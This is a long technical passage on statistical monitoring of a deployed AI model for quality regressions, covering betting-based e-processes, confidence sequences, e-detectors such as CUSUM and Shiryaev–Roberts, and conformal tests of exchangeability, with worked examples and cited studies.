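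The best λ depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose the mean rises by δ and the standard deviation is σ. Since ln(1 + y) is roughly y − y²/2 for small y, the best λ is about δ/(σ² + δ²), and its growth is about δ²/(2(σ² + δ²)). The test therefore detects a change much faster when the scores are less noisy. A yes-or-no flag whose rate rises from 20% to 25% takes about 400 outputs to detect at α = 5%, while a graded score with the same two means and a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 30.

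In practice the team must learn λ from the data as they arrive, using a mixture or a plug-in rule. Any such rule is valid if it chooses each λ using only earlier data, but some rules detect a change faster than others. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that the Online Newton Step, a popular updating rule, lacks the kind of guarantee that the universal portfolio has, and that wealth can grow more slowly under it than under the best fixed bet.

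### Confidence sequences

An alarm signals that the mean has risen above 2%, but not how far. To estimate the mean, the team can have the gambler play a separate game for each possible value m between 0 and 1, starting each with one dollar and using the factor 1 + λ(x − m). At any time, the values of m for which her wealth is still below 1/α form a confidence set. The sequence of these sets is called a confidence sequence, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of the sets contain the true mean.

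The proof needs only the game for the true mean. The set excludes the true mean only if the gambler's wealth in that game reaches 1/α, and by Ville's inequality the chance that this ever happens is at most α. Her wealth may reach 1/α in all the other games, and the set shrinks as it does, because each of those candidate means is then removed. The team can raise an alarm when the whole set lies above 2%, and can use the same intervals to track a model's error rate.

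Software can't run infinitely many games, so it tests a fine grid of values or solves for the two ends of the interval. *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (Orabona and Jun, 2021) uses universal-portfolio bets to obtain intervals that always exclude some values, even after a single observation.

The empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence avoids the search. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas center it on a weighted average of the scores, Σλᵢxᵢ/Σλᵢ, with a half-width of

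[ln(2/α) + Σ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ₋₁)² (−ln(1 − λᵢ) − λᵢ)] / Σλᵢ.

Here x̄ᵢ₋₁ is a running estimate of the mean from earlier scores, and each λᵢ is a predictable number between 0 and 1. The squared differences measure how much the scores vary, so the interval is narrow when they vary little. Hoeffding's inequality, the classical alternative, allows for the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have. For a flag rate of 2%, its interval is therefore about 3.6 times as wide in large samples. With λ tuned for 10,000 outputs, the half-width is about 0.4 percentage points for the variance-based interval and 1.4 for Hoeffding's.

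This formula uses bets that are slightly unfavorable to the gambler, so its intervals are usually wider than those from the exact game, especially when the scores are lopsided and vary little. But it is quick to compute. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found it more than 500 times faster than an earlier mixture version of similar width. GLIDE uses a mixture that puts equal weight on every bet between 0 and 1. According to its documentation, a well-tuned mixture would be tighter, but with equal weights the user has nothing to set.

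### A random threshold at the last look

If the team retires the assistant before wealth reaches 20, part of the false-alarm probability allowed by Ville's inequality goes unused, because the inequality also covers the outputs that will never arrive. *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) gives a way to use some of it. The team draws a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the data, and rejects the null hypothesis if wealth is at least U/α. If the final wealth W is below 1/α, the chance of rejection is αW. With α = 0.05, a wealth of 8.25 gives a 41% chance. The expected wealth of a healthy assistant at any stopping time is at most 1, so the overall false-alarm probability is still at most α.

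If monitoring in the running example ends at output 190, the extra draw raises the chance of detecting the 5% regression from 60% to 67%. Ramdas and Manole simulated a related test that also averages the final wealth over 100 random reorderings of the data. It gained up to 20 percentage points over the standard betting test. The team can also report its last confidence interval at the less strict level α/U.

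The random draw can be made only once, at the end, because false alarms would accumulate if it were repeated at every check, just as they do with repeated p-values. The method is therefore useful for ending a fixed trial of a new model, but of little use for a monitor meant to keep running. Because the draw is random, two teams with identical data may also reach different verdicts.

### Rare faults

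For rare faults the main obstacle is the lack of information in each output. Suppose a harmful kind of answer appears once in 100,000 outputs when the assistant is healthy and three times in 100,000 after a regression. The log-growth of the best possible bet is

0.00003 ln 3 + 0.99997 ln(0.99997/0.99999) ≈ 0.000013

per output. At α = 5%, detection takes about 231,000 outputs even for a gambler who knows both rates exactly. By then the faulty assistant has given about seven harmful answers on average, where a healthy one would have given two or three. The lower bound of Agrawal and colleagues applies here too, so a better betting strategy can't reduce the number.

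A service that scores a million outputs a day would need less than six hours. One that scores 1,000 a day would need more than seven months. It could shorten the wait only by scoring more outputs or by finding a more common warning sign that rises at the same time.

These figures also assume a perfect judge. If the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 2% of the others, the regression raises the overall flag rate only from about 2.001% to 2.003%. Detecting that increase would take about 300 million outputs.

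## What happens when a monitor runs for months before anything changes?

The detection times so far apply only if the assistant is already faulty when the gambler makes her first bet. Most regressions arrive later, with a new release or a fault in the serving software, and a single e-process detects these very slowly.

### How a healthy assistant drains the stake

While the assistant is healthy, the gambler's log-wealth changes on average by

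0.02 ln(0.05/0.02) + 0.98 ln(0.95/0.98) = −0.0121

per output. After 10,000 healthy outputs it stands at about −121, which leaves her with 2 × 10^−53 dollars. If the flag rate then rises to 5%, her log-wealth grows by 0.0163 per output, but it has to recover the 121 units it lost and then gain the 3 units that an alarm requires. That takes about 7,600 outputs, against 184 from a fresh start.

Each healthy output before a regression delays its detection by about 0.75 outputs. At 1,000 outputs a day, a regression that begins after three months would go unnoticed for roughly two more months. The 5% limit on false alarms still holds, but by then the monitor can hardly raise any alarm.

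Giving the gambler a new dollar whenever she runs low would restore the speed but break the guarantee, just as testing a new window every hour did. She can either ration her original dollar or take new ones and accept a different guarantee.

### Rationing one dollar

To make her dollar last, she divides it among envelopes before monitoring starts, one for each output at which a regression might begin. Envelope j holds 1/(j(j+1)) dollars, so the first three hold 50 cents, about 17 cents and about 8 cents. The amounts add up to one dollar because 1/(j(j+1)) = 1/j − 1/(j+1). She opens envelope j just before output j and bets its contents from then on.

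If e_t is the factor for output t (2.5 for a flag, 0.969 for a clean output), the money in play follows the rule

S_t = (S_(t−1) + 1/(t(t+1))) × e_t.

The software therefore stores one number, no matter how many envelopes are open. The money in play plus the money in unopened envelopes is a test supermartingale that starts at one dollar. By Ville's inequality, the chance that S ever reaches 20 on a healthy assistant is still at most 5%.

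Suppose the regression begins after 10,000 healthy outputs. The next envelope holds about a hundred-millionth of a dollar, which must grow by a factor of 2 billion to reach $20. That takes ln(2 × 10^9)/0.0163, or about 1,300 outputs. The envelopes opened just before and after this one also grow, so the total usually reaches $20 sooner.

The delay now grows with the logarithm of the assistant's age. With these weights, each tenfold increase in the number of healthy outputs adds about 280 outputs to the delay. Weights that shrink more slowly add less. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses weights proportional to 1/(j (1 + ln j)²), which would reduce the delay from 1,300 outputs to about 1,070.

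### Why the delay has to grow

No choice of weights or other method can remove this growth in delay while keeping a lifetime limit on false alarms. Suppose a rule has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% and an average delay of at most D, however late the regression comes. By Markov's inequality, the delay exceeds 4D at most 25% of the time. A false alarm comes before the regression at most 5% of the time. So the rule raises its alarm within 4D outputs after the regression at least 70% of the time.

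We can divide the stream into consecutive windows of d = 4D outputs and compare an assistant that regresses at the start of one window with an assistant that stays healthy. Any given record up to the end of that window is at most 2.5^d times as probable for the regressed assistant, because each flag in the window multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 2.5 and each clean output multiplies it by less than 1. The healthy assistant must therefore trigger an alarm inside the window with probability at least 0.7/2.5^d. This lower bound may be tiny, but it is the same for every window. The first alarm can fall in only one window, so the probabilities add up, and over enough windows their sum exceeds 5%, which means no such rule can exist.

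Statisticians call this comparison a change of measure. Saha and Ramdas make it sharper by replacing the worst-case factor 2.5^d with the typical one, e^(0.0163d) in the running example. If a rule is to work equally well in each of N windows, the delay must be at least about

(ln(1/α) + ln N) / KL,

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, 0.0163 here. Logarithmic growth is thus the least a team can pay, and the envelopes achieve it.

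### A new dollar for every output

The alternative is to give the gambler one new dollar before every output and let her bet everything she has:

M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) × e_t, with M_0 = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s. If the assistant hasn't changed, her expected wealth can now keep rising, but it can't exceed the number of dollars she has received. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) uses this property to define an e-detector as a nonnegative process M such that, when nothing has changed, E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] at every stopping time τ.

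The Shiryaev–Roberts process qualifies because its expected value when monitoring stops is at most E[τ], where τ is the number of outputs monitored. The bettor receives dollar j only if monitoring is still running at output j, so she receives E[τ] dollars on average. She bets each dollar in a game that is fair or unfavorable given everything before, so each dollar received is worth at most one dollar on average when monitoring stops.

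The guarantee concerns the average run length, the expected number of outputs before a false alarm when nothing changes. Let T be the first time M reaches a threshold A. If T might be infinite, its average is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise M is at least A when the alarm comes, so

A ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T],

and the average run length is at least A. A similar argument limits early false alarms. If monitoring stops at the alarm or at output n, whichever comes first, M is at least A in the runs that have raised an alarm and its average is at most n. Hence

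P(T ≤ n) ≤ n/A.

With A = 100,000, a healthy assistant has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in its first 1,000 outputs. After a regression, the next dollar received has to grow to 100,000, which takes ln(100,000)/0.0163, or about 700 outputs, no matter how long the assistant was healthy beforehand.

| Healthy outputs before the regression | Delay, single e-process | Delay, one dollar in envelopes | Delay, e-detector with A = 100,000 |
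|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 184 | 227 | 707 |
| 1,000 | 930 | 1,033 | 707 |
| 10,000 | 7,644 | 1,316 | 707 |
| 100,000 | 74,800 | 1,600 | 707 |
| 1,000,000 | 746,000 | 1,880 | 707 |

These figures leave out overshoot and include only the bets that start right after the regression. In the last row, the e-detector has probably raised several false alarms before the regression, and the figure of 707 applies only if the team reset it after each one.

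Shin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the delay that allows for random variation. In the running example, the bound is about 870 outputs. It applies to a strict measure that Gary Lorden introduced in 1971, the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible time and follows the worst possible record.

### The CUSUM version

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a procedure that E. S. Page published in 1954. In e-detector form it is

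M_t = max(1, M_(t−1)) × e_t.

In the CUSUM version, the gambler receives money only when she has less than a dollar, and then just enough to bring her back to one dollar. Her wealth equals the wealth from the best single starting time so far, while the Shiryaev–Roberts total adds up the wealth from all starting times. The CUSUM value therefore never exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts total, so a threshold of A also gives CUSUM an average run length of at least A.

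For CUSUM, a threshold of A can be far too cautious. Shin and colleagues give the extreme case of a gambler who never bets. Her Shiryaev–Roberts total rises by one dollar per output and reaches A at output A, while her CUSUM value stays at 1 forever. If the team knows the healthy distribution exactly, it can simulate the stream and find a lower CUSUM threshold whose average run length is exactly A. If the team also knows the new distribution, no other rule with the same average run length has a shorter delay, by Lorden's measure, than CUSUM with that lower threshold. If the team can't simulate the healthy stream, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts, because at the same threshold it never raises its alarm later than CUSUM.

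The paper compares Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved after LeBron James returned in 2014. The data were the team's winning or losing margins over eight seasons, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the null hypothesis was an average margin of −1 point or worse. With both thresholds at 1,000, Shiryaev–Roberts raised its alarm in March 2015 and CUSUM in February 2016.

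### What an average run length leaves out

A long average run length does not by itself prevent early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule that raises a false alarm at observation 1 with probability one half and otherwise at observation 7, for an average run length of 4. An e-detector with threshold A raises a false alarm by observation n with probability at most n/A, so one with threshold 4 would raise a false alarm at observation 1 at most a quarter of the time.

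The bound also holds when the length of the period depends on the data. If the team retires the assistant at a stopping time σ, the chance of a false alarm before then is at most E[σ]/A. Ramdas also proves the converse, that every alarm rule satisfying this inequality for all stopping times comes from an e-detector crossing A. A team that wants this protection can therefore use only e-detectors without excluding any valid alarm rule. The same is true of e-processes for a team that wants a lifetime limit.

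An e-detector gives up some speed at launch. Ramdas compares control charts for normally distributed measurements, all with an average run length of 100. One chart has a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first measurement and is stricter afterwards. If the mean has already shifted by one standard deviation at launch, this chart detects the shift on the first measurement 39% of the time, whereas no e-detector with threshold 100 can exceed 9%. The chart is slower for later shifts, averaging 11.5 measurements to detect them, compared with 10.8 for a chart with a constant threshold. A team that distrusts a new release might still choose this chart, but it would have to expect a false alarm at one launch in ten.

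Without the limit on early false alarms, the average run length can be almost meaningless. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) constructs a case in which no e-process can grow at a positive rate after the change, but a rule with any desired average run length detects the change within two observations on average. Requiring the rule to also satisfy P(T ≤ n) ≤ n/A rules out such cases. For independent observations, a rule can then detect every change in a given class, with a delay proportional to ln A, exactly when a power-one test exists for the same class. Such a test requires a countable list of events, each about a finite block of observations, such that every faulty distribution makes at least one of them more probable than any healthy distribution does. In the running example, the list needs only one event, which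 is that the judge flags the next output.

### How long detection takes in practice

The figure of 707 outputs applies only if the gambler knows the new flag rate. If she doesn't, she can split each new dollar among several bets, because an average of e-detectors is an e-detector. Shin and colleagues show how to choose the bets and how much they lengthen the detection delay. For a rise to 5%, their bound on the delay increases from about 870 outputs to about 1,180 if the team knows only that the new rate lies between 3% and 10%.

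In their simulations, a success rate of 50% rises to 60% at some point in the first 500 observations, and the target average run length is 500. A CUSUM procedure that is given the new rate, with a threshold calibrated by simulation, has an average delay of 91 observations when the change comes at the worst time. A generalized likelihood ratio method, which re-estimates the new rate for every possible starting time, averages 124. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector is given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, and uses the uncalibrated threshold of 500, which is cautious in theory. It is still often as fast as the CUSUM procedure, and faster when the change comes close to observation 500. In most settings it also has the fewest runs with an alarm before the change.

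Confidence sequences are another option, and they don't require the team to know the healthy mean. The simplest version raises an alarm when the current interval no longer overlaps some earlier one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that this method's lifetime false-alarm probability is at most α, but that its delay in detecting late changes grows roughly as the square root of the number of healthy observations. The delay grows because the interval describes the average of the whole record. After 10,000 healthy outputs and 100 faulty ones, that average has moved by only about 1% of the true change.

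An improved method builds a second confidence sequence backward from the latest observation and raises an alarm when the forward and backward intervals stop overlapping. The backward sequence starts with the newest data, so a long healthy history doesn't dilute the evidence of a change. The average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, and the bound on the detection delay no longer grows when the change comes later. In one run on normally distributed data with standard deviation 1, the mean rises from 0 to 0.4 after observation 800, and the method detects the change at observation 1,264.

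Saha and Ramdas use e-detectors for the same situation. Their possible healthy and faulty distributions come from one family and overlap, so a 5% flag rate, for example, could be normal for one assistant and a regression for another. The detector runs a separate Shiryaev–Roberts total against every candidate healthy distribution and takes the lowest, so an alarm means there is strong evidence against every explanation in which nothing changed. When the change comes late enough for the healthy period to reveal the old distribution, the detection delay approaches ln A/KL, the same delay the team would get if it had known that distribution from the start.

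In a test on normal data whose mean shifts after 500 observations, with A = 1,000, the e-detector took an average of 17.3 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with a value of 13.8 for (ln A)/KL. A method that starts a new confidence sequence at every observation took 28.5. For a shift of two standard deviations, the e-detector took 5.2 observations and the confidence sequences took 6.3.

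A monitor may never detect a change that comes early. If the assistant regresses after its first 50 outputs and the team doesn't know the healthy flag rate, the record looks much like that of an assistant that has always had a 5% flag rate. Saha and Ramdas prove a bound under which a rule with a 5% lifetime false-alarm probability then has at most a 43% chance of ever raising an alarm. Because there is always some chance that the alarm never comes, the average delay under a limit on lifetime false alarms is infinite in their setting.

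### Two meanings of α = 0.05

For an e-process, α = 0.05 means a threshold of 20 and at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In change detection, α is often the reciprocal of the average run length. Shin and colleagues use it this way, so their α = 0.05 guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 outputs apart on average.

The difference is large in the running example. If the team runs the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with a threshold of 20, the alarm comes by output 33 even if the judge flags nothing. The gambler loses 3% of her money on each clean output but receives a new dollar each time, so she has more than $20 after 33 outputs. An average run length of 100,000 corresponds to α = 0.00001 in this notation. A report on a monitor should therefore state the guarantee in words, as either the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life or the average number of outputs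 between false alarms.

Which guarantee is better depends mainly on what an alarm triggers. If it automatically withdraws a model from service, a lifetime limit seems worth the extra delay. In the table, that delay is about 1,200 outputs after a million healthy ones, or a little over a day for a service that scores 1,000 a day. If an alarm only asks an engineer to look at some outputs, an occasional false alarm does little harm, and the average run length is the more natural choice.

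The team can then choose A based on how many false alarms it is willing to investigate. At 1,000 scored outputs a day, allowing one false alarm a year means A = 365,000 and a delay of about 790 outputs. Doubling A adds only about 43 outputs to the delay. But A has to reflect the total workload, because a company that runs 1,000 such monitors, each with A = 100,000, could see ten false alarms a day.

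A team that knows how long it will keep the assistant can get both guarantees from one e-detector. If it plans to score at most n = 1 million outputs and sets A to 20 million, the chance of a false alarm in that time is at most n/A, or 5%. The detection delay is about 1,030 outputs, no matter when the regression occurs.

### Resetting after an alarm

After an alarm, the team investigates, repairs the fault or finds none, and restarts the monitor. Restarting an e-detector means setting M back to zero and betting only on later outputs. The argument for the average run length still applies, because each new dollar goes into a game that is fair given everything that has already happened. So if the assistant is healthy when monitoring resumes, the expected wait for the next false alarm is again at least A.

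Without a reset, old evidence still counts toward the next alarm. After a false alarm at 100,000, the total takes roughly 380 healthy outputs to fall to 1,000, and a few chance flags in that time could push it over the threshold again.

Resetting the monitor also helps show whether the repair worked, since a quick second alarm is good evidence that it failed. If the assistant is healthy, the chance of another alarm within 700 outputs of the reset is at most 0.7%. If the flag rate is still 5%, another alarm is likely within about 700 outputs.

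Resets need more care under a lifetime limit on false alarms, because each reset adds another 5% risk of one. This matters little if the team resets only after false alarms, since a second false alarm requires a first and the chance of two is at most 0.25%. But if the team also starts a new e-process with every release, the 5% risks accumulate.

The team can avoid this by dividing the dollar among releases, giving release k a share of 1/(k(k+1)). The e-process for the tenth release would then start from one dollar with a threshold of 2,200 instead of 20, and would need about 470 outputs instead of 184 to detect a regression that arrives with the release. To cover regressions that begin later, the team would have to divide the release's share again among envelopes for its individual outputs.

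## Can a monitor work when the healthy distribution is unknown?

Most of the bets so far depend on knowing that the healthy flag rate is 2%. A team launching a new assistant doesn't know its healthy rate, and relying on an estimate is risky. If the true rate is 2%, about 15% of calibration sets of 1,000 outputs contain 15 flags or fewer. A team that takes 1.5% as the healthy rate gives its gambler favorable odds even though the assistant hasn't changed. With the best bet, she would reach $20 after about 3,900 outputs.

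The alternative is to test the null hypothesis that the stream is exchangeable, which doesn't require specifying a rate. A stream is exchangeable if shuffling its outputs wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent outputs from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, whatever that distribution is. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable stream behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn all the outputs independently from it.

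A stream whose flag rate rises from 2% to 5% is not exchangeable, because flags are more frequent toward the end. A stream whose flag rate has been 5% since the first output is exchangeable. The null hypothesis is therefore that nothing has changed, which can be true even if the assistant has performed badly from the start.

### Ranking each score among the earlier ones

Suppose a judge gives each output a fault score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for worse outputs. When the nth score arrives, the monitor counts how many of the n scores so far are higher, and how many are equal, including the new one itself. The conformal p-value is

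p_n = (number higher + θ_n × number equal) / n,

where θ_n is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An unusually bad output gets a small p-value.

If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are uniform between 0 and 1. With ten different scores, for example, each is equally likely to have arrived last, so the last score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The random θ then spreads the p-value evenly over the tenth of the interval corresponding to that rank.

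The p-values are also independent of each other. Ten scores can arrive in 10! equally likely orders. The first score has one possible rank when it arrives, the second has two, and so on up to ten, so there are also 1 × 2 × … × 10 = 10! possible sequences of ranks. Each sequence matches exactly one order, so all sequences are equally likely, which makes the ranks independent. This argument doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores.

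The scoring method must give each observation the same score regardless of the order in which the observations arrive (Vovk, 2019, *Testing randomness*). A judge meets this condition if it stays fixed throughout, but not if the team adjusts it halfway through.

### Betting on small p-values

The gambler can now bet that small p-values will turn up too often. For each p-value she multiplies her wealth by

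f(p) = εp^(ε−1),

where ε is between 0 and 1. The area under this curve is exactly 1, so her expected factor is 1 when the p-values are uniform. A smaller ε makes the bet more extreme, and at ε = 1 she bets nothing. The product of her factors is a conformal test martingale, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the stream is exchangeable.

Here are ten invented scores, with a regression after the sixth. The bet uses ε = 0.5, so the factor is 0.5/√p. A real monitor would draw each θ at random, but this example sets them all to 0.5 to make the arithmetic easy to check.

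| Output | Fault score | Earlier scores that are higher | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.167 | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.917 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.071 | 1.87 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.063 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
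| 9 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.278 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.050 | 2.24 | 1.20 |

Instead of choosing one value of ε, the gambler can spread her dollar evenly over all values between 0 and 1. Her average wealth is then $0.30 after six outputs and $0.95 after ten. Ten scores can't provide much evidence, because even a record high at the tenth output can have a p-value as large as 0.1. If the monitor starts with 1,000 healthy scores for comparison, a record high has a p-value below 0.001.

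In *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012), Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues ran the averaged bet on 9,298 handwritten digits from US postal codes, whose original order is known not to be exchangeable. Wealth reached 2 × 10^10, but ended at about 0.01 when they shuffled the digits first.

Bets on small p-values miss other kinds of change. If a new model version makes the judge's scores bunch together in the middle of their old range, small p-values become rarer and the gambler loses money. Fedorova and colleagues therefore estimate the distribution of past p-values and bet that the next one will follow it. If the p-values settle into a stable distribution and the estimate converges to it, wealth under this plug-in bet grows in the long run at least as fast as under any fixed bet. Vovk tried a histogram version on 740 records of absence from a Brazilian courier company,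 where large p-values were more common than small ones. Wealth reached 100.5, but the evidence appeared only after about 650 records.

Everything in the previous section about late changes also applies here, with f(p) as the factor for each output. For example, Vovk proves that the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure keeps its guarantee on the average run length. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, recommends conformal martingales for detecting a change in the whole stream and ordinary conformal tests for finding individual outliers.

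### How faulty outputs enter the comparison sample

With yes-or-no flags, the p-value of a flagged output lies below the share of outputs flagged so far, and the p-value of a clean output lies above it. After a long healthy period that share is about 2%. If the flag rate then rises to 5%, about 5% of the p-values fall below 0.02. The best bet multiplies wealth by 2.5 for each p-value below 0.02 and by 0.969 for each of the others. This is the same bet the original gambler makes, so just after the change, a gambler who knows the new rate does equally well without knowing the old one.

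But every faulty output then joins the sample that later outputs are compared with. After 1,000 healthy and 1,000 faulty outputs, 3.5% of that sample is flagged, and the best possible log-growth has fallen from 0.0163 to 0.0030 per output. However long the stream runs, even the best bets gain on average only about 0.0121 units of log-wealth in total for each healthy output before the change. That is 12 units after 1,000 healthy outputs, when an alarm at α = 5% needs 3. After 200 healthy outputs it is 2.4, so the monitor will probably miss the regression.

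A cleverer bet can't remove this limit, which is the same obstacle that very early changes posed in the previous section.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) call this effect decay in *Retrain or not retrain*. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then ran the monitor on about 1,100 more white wines followed by 1,599 reds. The monitor's wealth usually rose steeply soon after the first reds. But in some runs it stopped growing around the 2,000th wine, by which time red wines had become normal.

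When drift is gradual, drifted outputs become part of the sample that later outputs are compared with. If the flag rate climbs steadily from 2% at launch to 5%, then by the time it reaches 5%, the average so far is 3.5%. Over a climb lasting 10,000 outputs, the best bets would increase log-wealth by about 11, compared with 58 if the team had known the healthy rate.

Freezing the comparison sample would keep faulty outputs out of it, but the p-values would no longer be independent, because they would all depend on the same sample's random error. Suppose a healthy assistant has 2% of its outputs flagged, but a frozen sample of 1,000 outputs happens to contain only 15 flags instead of the expected 20. The assistant would then get too many small p-values for as long as that sample was used, and a gambler who noticed could profit by betting on them.

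### Why the gambler must not see the scores

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for yes-or-no data, a test supermartingale for exchangeability never rises if it uses the full record, so it can't accumulate evidence against exchangeability.

A single bet shows why. Suppose the gambler has seen some outputs and chooses a factor a for a flag and b for a clean output. The healthy rate p could be anything, so the bet has to satisfy

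pa + (1 − p)b ≤ 1

for every p between 0 and 1. When p is close to 1, this forces a to be at most 1. When p is close to 0, it forces b to be at most 1. Her wealth can't grow whatever the judge does. In the earlier sections she could win after a regression because she accepted losses at 2%, but now any rate might be the healthy one.

Ramdas and colleagues prove more generally that if a process is a supermartingale at every constant rate, it remains one when the rate can change before each output in any way that depends on the past. Such streams include every possible distribution over flags, and therefore every regression the team would like to detect.

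A conformal martingale can work when the healthy distribution is unknown because the gambler sees only the p-values. Her bets are fair given the earlier p-values, but not given the scores behind them. Vovk points out that for yes-or-no data the random θ is also essential. Without it, each gain or loss would reveal whether the output had a flag, so she would again have the full data.

As a result, the gambler's expected wealth is guaranteed to be at most 1 only if the stopping rule depends only on the p-values. Suppose a test covers two outputs, each with a 50% chance of a flag. The gambler bets nothing on the first. On the second, she doubles her money if the p-value is below 0.5 and loses everything otherwise. Her expected wealth at the end is 1.

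Now suppose an engineer reads the first output and ends the test if it is flagged. If the first output is clean, a flag on the second always gives a p-value below 0.5 and doubles her money, while another clean output is a tie and leaves her with $1 on average. She has avoided the case in which she is certain to lose, a flag followed by a clean output, so her expected wealth at the end is now $1.25.

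Even if the team reads the outputs, the chance of a false alarm (wealth ever reaching 20) is still at most 5%, and stopping early can only reduce it. But the team can't use what it reads to choose the next bets, or to choose the moment at which it reports the wealth as an e-value. This restriction matters for a deployed assistant because engineers read its outputs when they investigate complaints.

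A general e-process avoids the restriction. Ramdas and colleagues let the gambler see everything, play a separate game against each possible constant flag rate, and report her lowest wealth. This can't exceed her wealth in the game against the true rate, so its expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time. The reported wealth is

R = (average probability of the record under the alternatives) / (probability of the record at the constant rate that fits it best).

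In the alternatives considered, the chance of a flag depends on whether the previous output was flagged. Averaging over all of these alternatives reduces the evidence by a factor of roughly t after t outputs, which is small compared with the evidence's exponential growth.

Ramdas and colleagues tried this e-process on 4,404 days of rain records from North London, and it clearly rejected exchangeability. It also detected a change in rate, which it wasn't designed to do. In a simulation with a rate of 10% for the first 5,000 observations and 40% for the next 5,000, the corresponding p-value fell below 10^−20. Most of the flags come in the second half, so over the whole record a flag is more likely after another flag than after a clean output. But the method misses some patterns. If two flags and two clean outputs alternate forever, a flag is equally common after a flag and after a clean output,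 and wealth shrinks toward zero. Ramdas and colleagues also sketch an e-process aimed at a single change. For each candidate change time, it estimates one rate before the change and another after it, and it averages the results over candidate times that double at each step.

### Monitoring calibration with PITMonitor

The scores in a conformal test can also measure how well a model's stated probabilities match what happens. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) does this with a monitor called PITMonitor. PIT stands for probability integral transform, the probability a forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If a model predicts a range of possible delivery times and the parcel arrives at the 90th percentile of that range, the transform is 0.9. These values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the model is perfectly calibrated. If the model is overconfident,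 they cluster near 0 and 1 because outcomes fall in the tails of its forecasts too often.

PITMonitor tests whether the distribution of the values stays the same, not whether it is uniform, so a consistently overconfident model raises no alarm. The monitor ranks each new value among the earlier ones, turns the rank into a p-value and bets using a histogram of past p-values. It uses the envelope scheme to handle late changes, so its lifetime false-alarm probability is at most α.

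Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. At α = 5%, it raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. ADWIN, an older detector that compares averages within a window of adjustable length, did better on every measure.

| | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm before the change | 3.8% | 0.9% |
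| Mean delay, sudden change | 77 | 27 |
| Mean delay, gradual change | 189 | 27 |
| Mean delay, local change that spreads | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN limits the false-alarm probability for each window but not for the whole stream, so its 0.9% false-alarm rate might rise over a much longer healthy period. Farran also ran six other detectors with their default settings, and four raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams, so the lack of a guarantee can matter even within 2,500 observations. But the benchmark gives no reason to prefer PITMonitor for a short deployment.

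The delay of 1,919 observations came from a change that at first affected only part of the input space and then spread in stages. Most forecasts were still as good as before, so the p-values stayed close to uniform and evidence built up slowly while the partly changed data joined the comparison sample. PITMonitor also estimates when the change began. Its average error was 1.2 observations for sudden changes and 1,839 for the spreading one, where it tends to pick the stage with the strongest change instead of the first.

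A long healthy history is also a problem, because the histogram then contains so many uniform p-values that it adapts slowly to a new pattern. The pattern may fade before the bets become profitable. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram from time to time.

### Allowing for an expected change in inputs

A test of exchangeability can raise an alarm at any lasting change, including a harmless one. For example, PITMonitor may raise one when a model's calibration improves. A test may also raise an alarm because an assistant's traffic shifts toward coding questions after a marketing campaign, or because it differs between weekdays and weekends.

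Which changes a monitor detects depends on the score it uses. In the wine experiments of Vovk and colleagues, a score that measured only how far each wine's chemistry was from the training data raised an alarm after a median of 29 red wines, compared with 55 for the fastest score based on prediction errors. The chemistry score doesn't depend on prediction quality, so it would have raised the alarm just as quickly if the model had predicted reds as well as whites. A score based on errors doesn't raise an alarm if the model still predicts well on the new inputs.

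Even error scores can change harmlessly if the new inputs are harder or easier than the old ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by weighting the comparison sample. Its monitor tolerates covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers doesn't. It should still raise an alarm at concept shift, when that relation changes. In the paper's example, a hospital model predicts the risk of sepsis. A larger share of young adults among the patients would be harmless, but a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children would be harmful.

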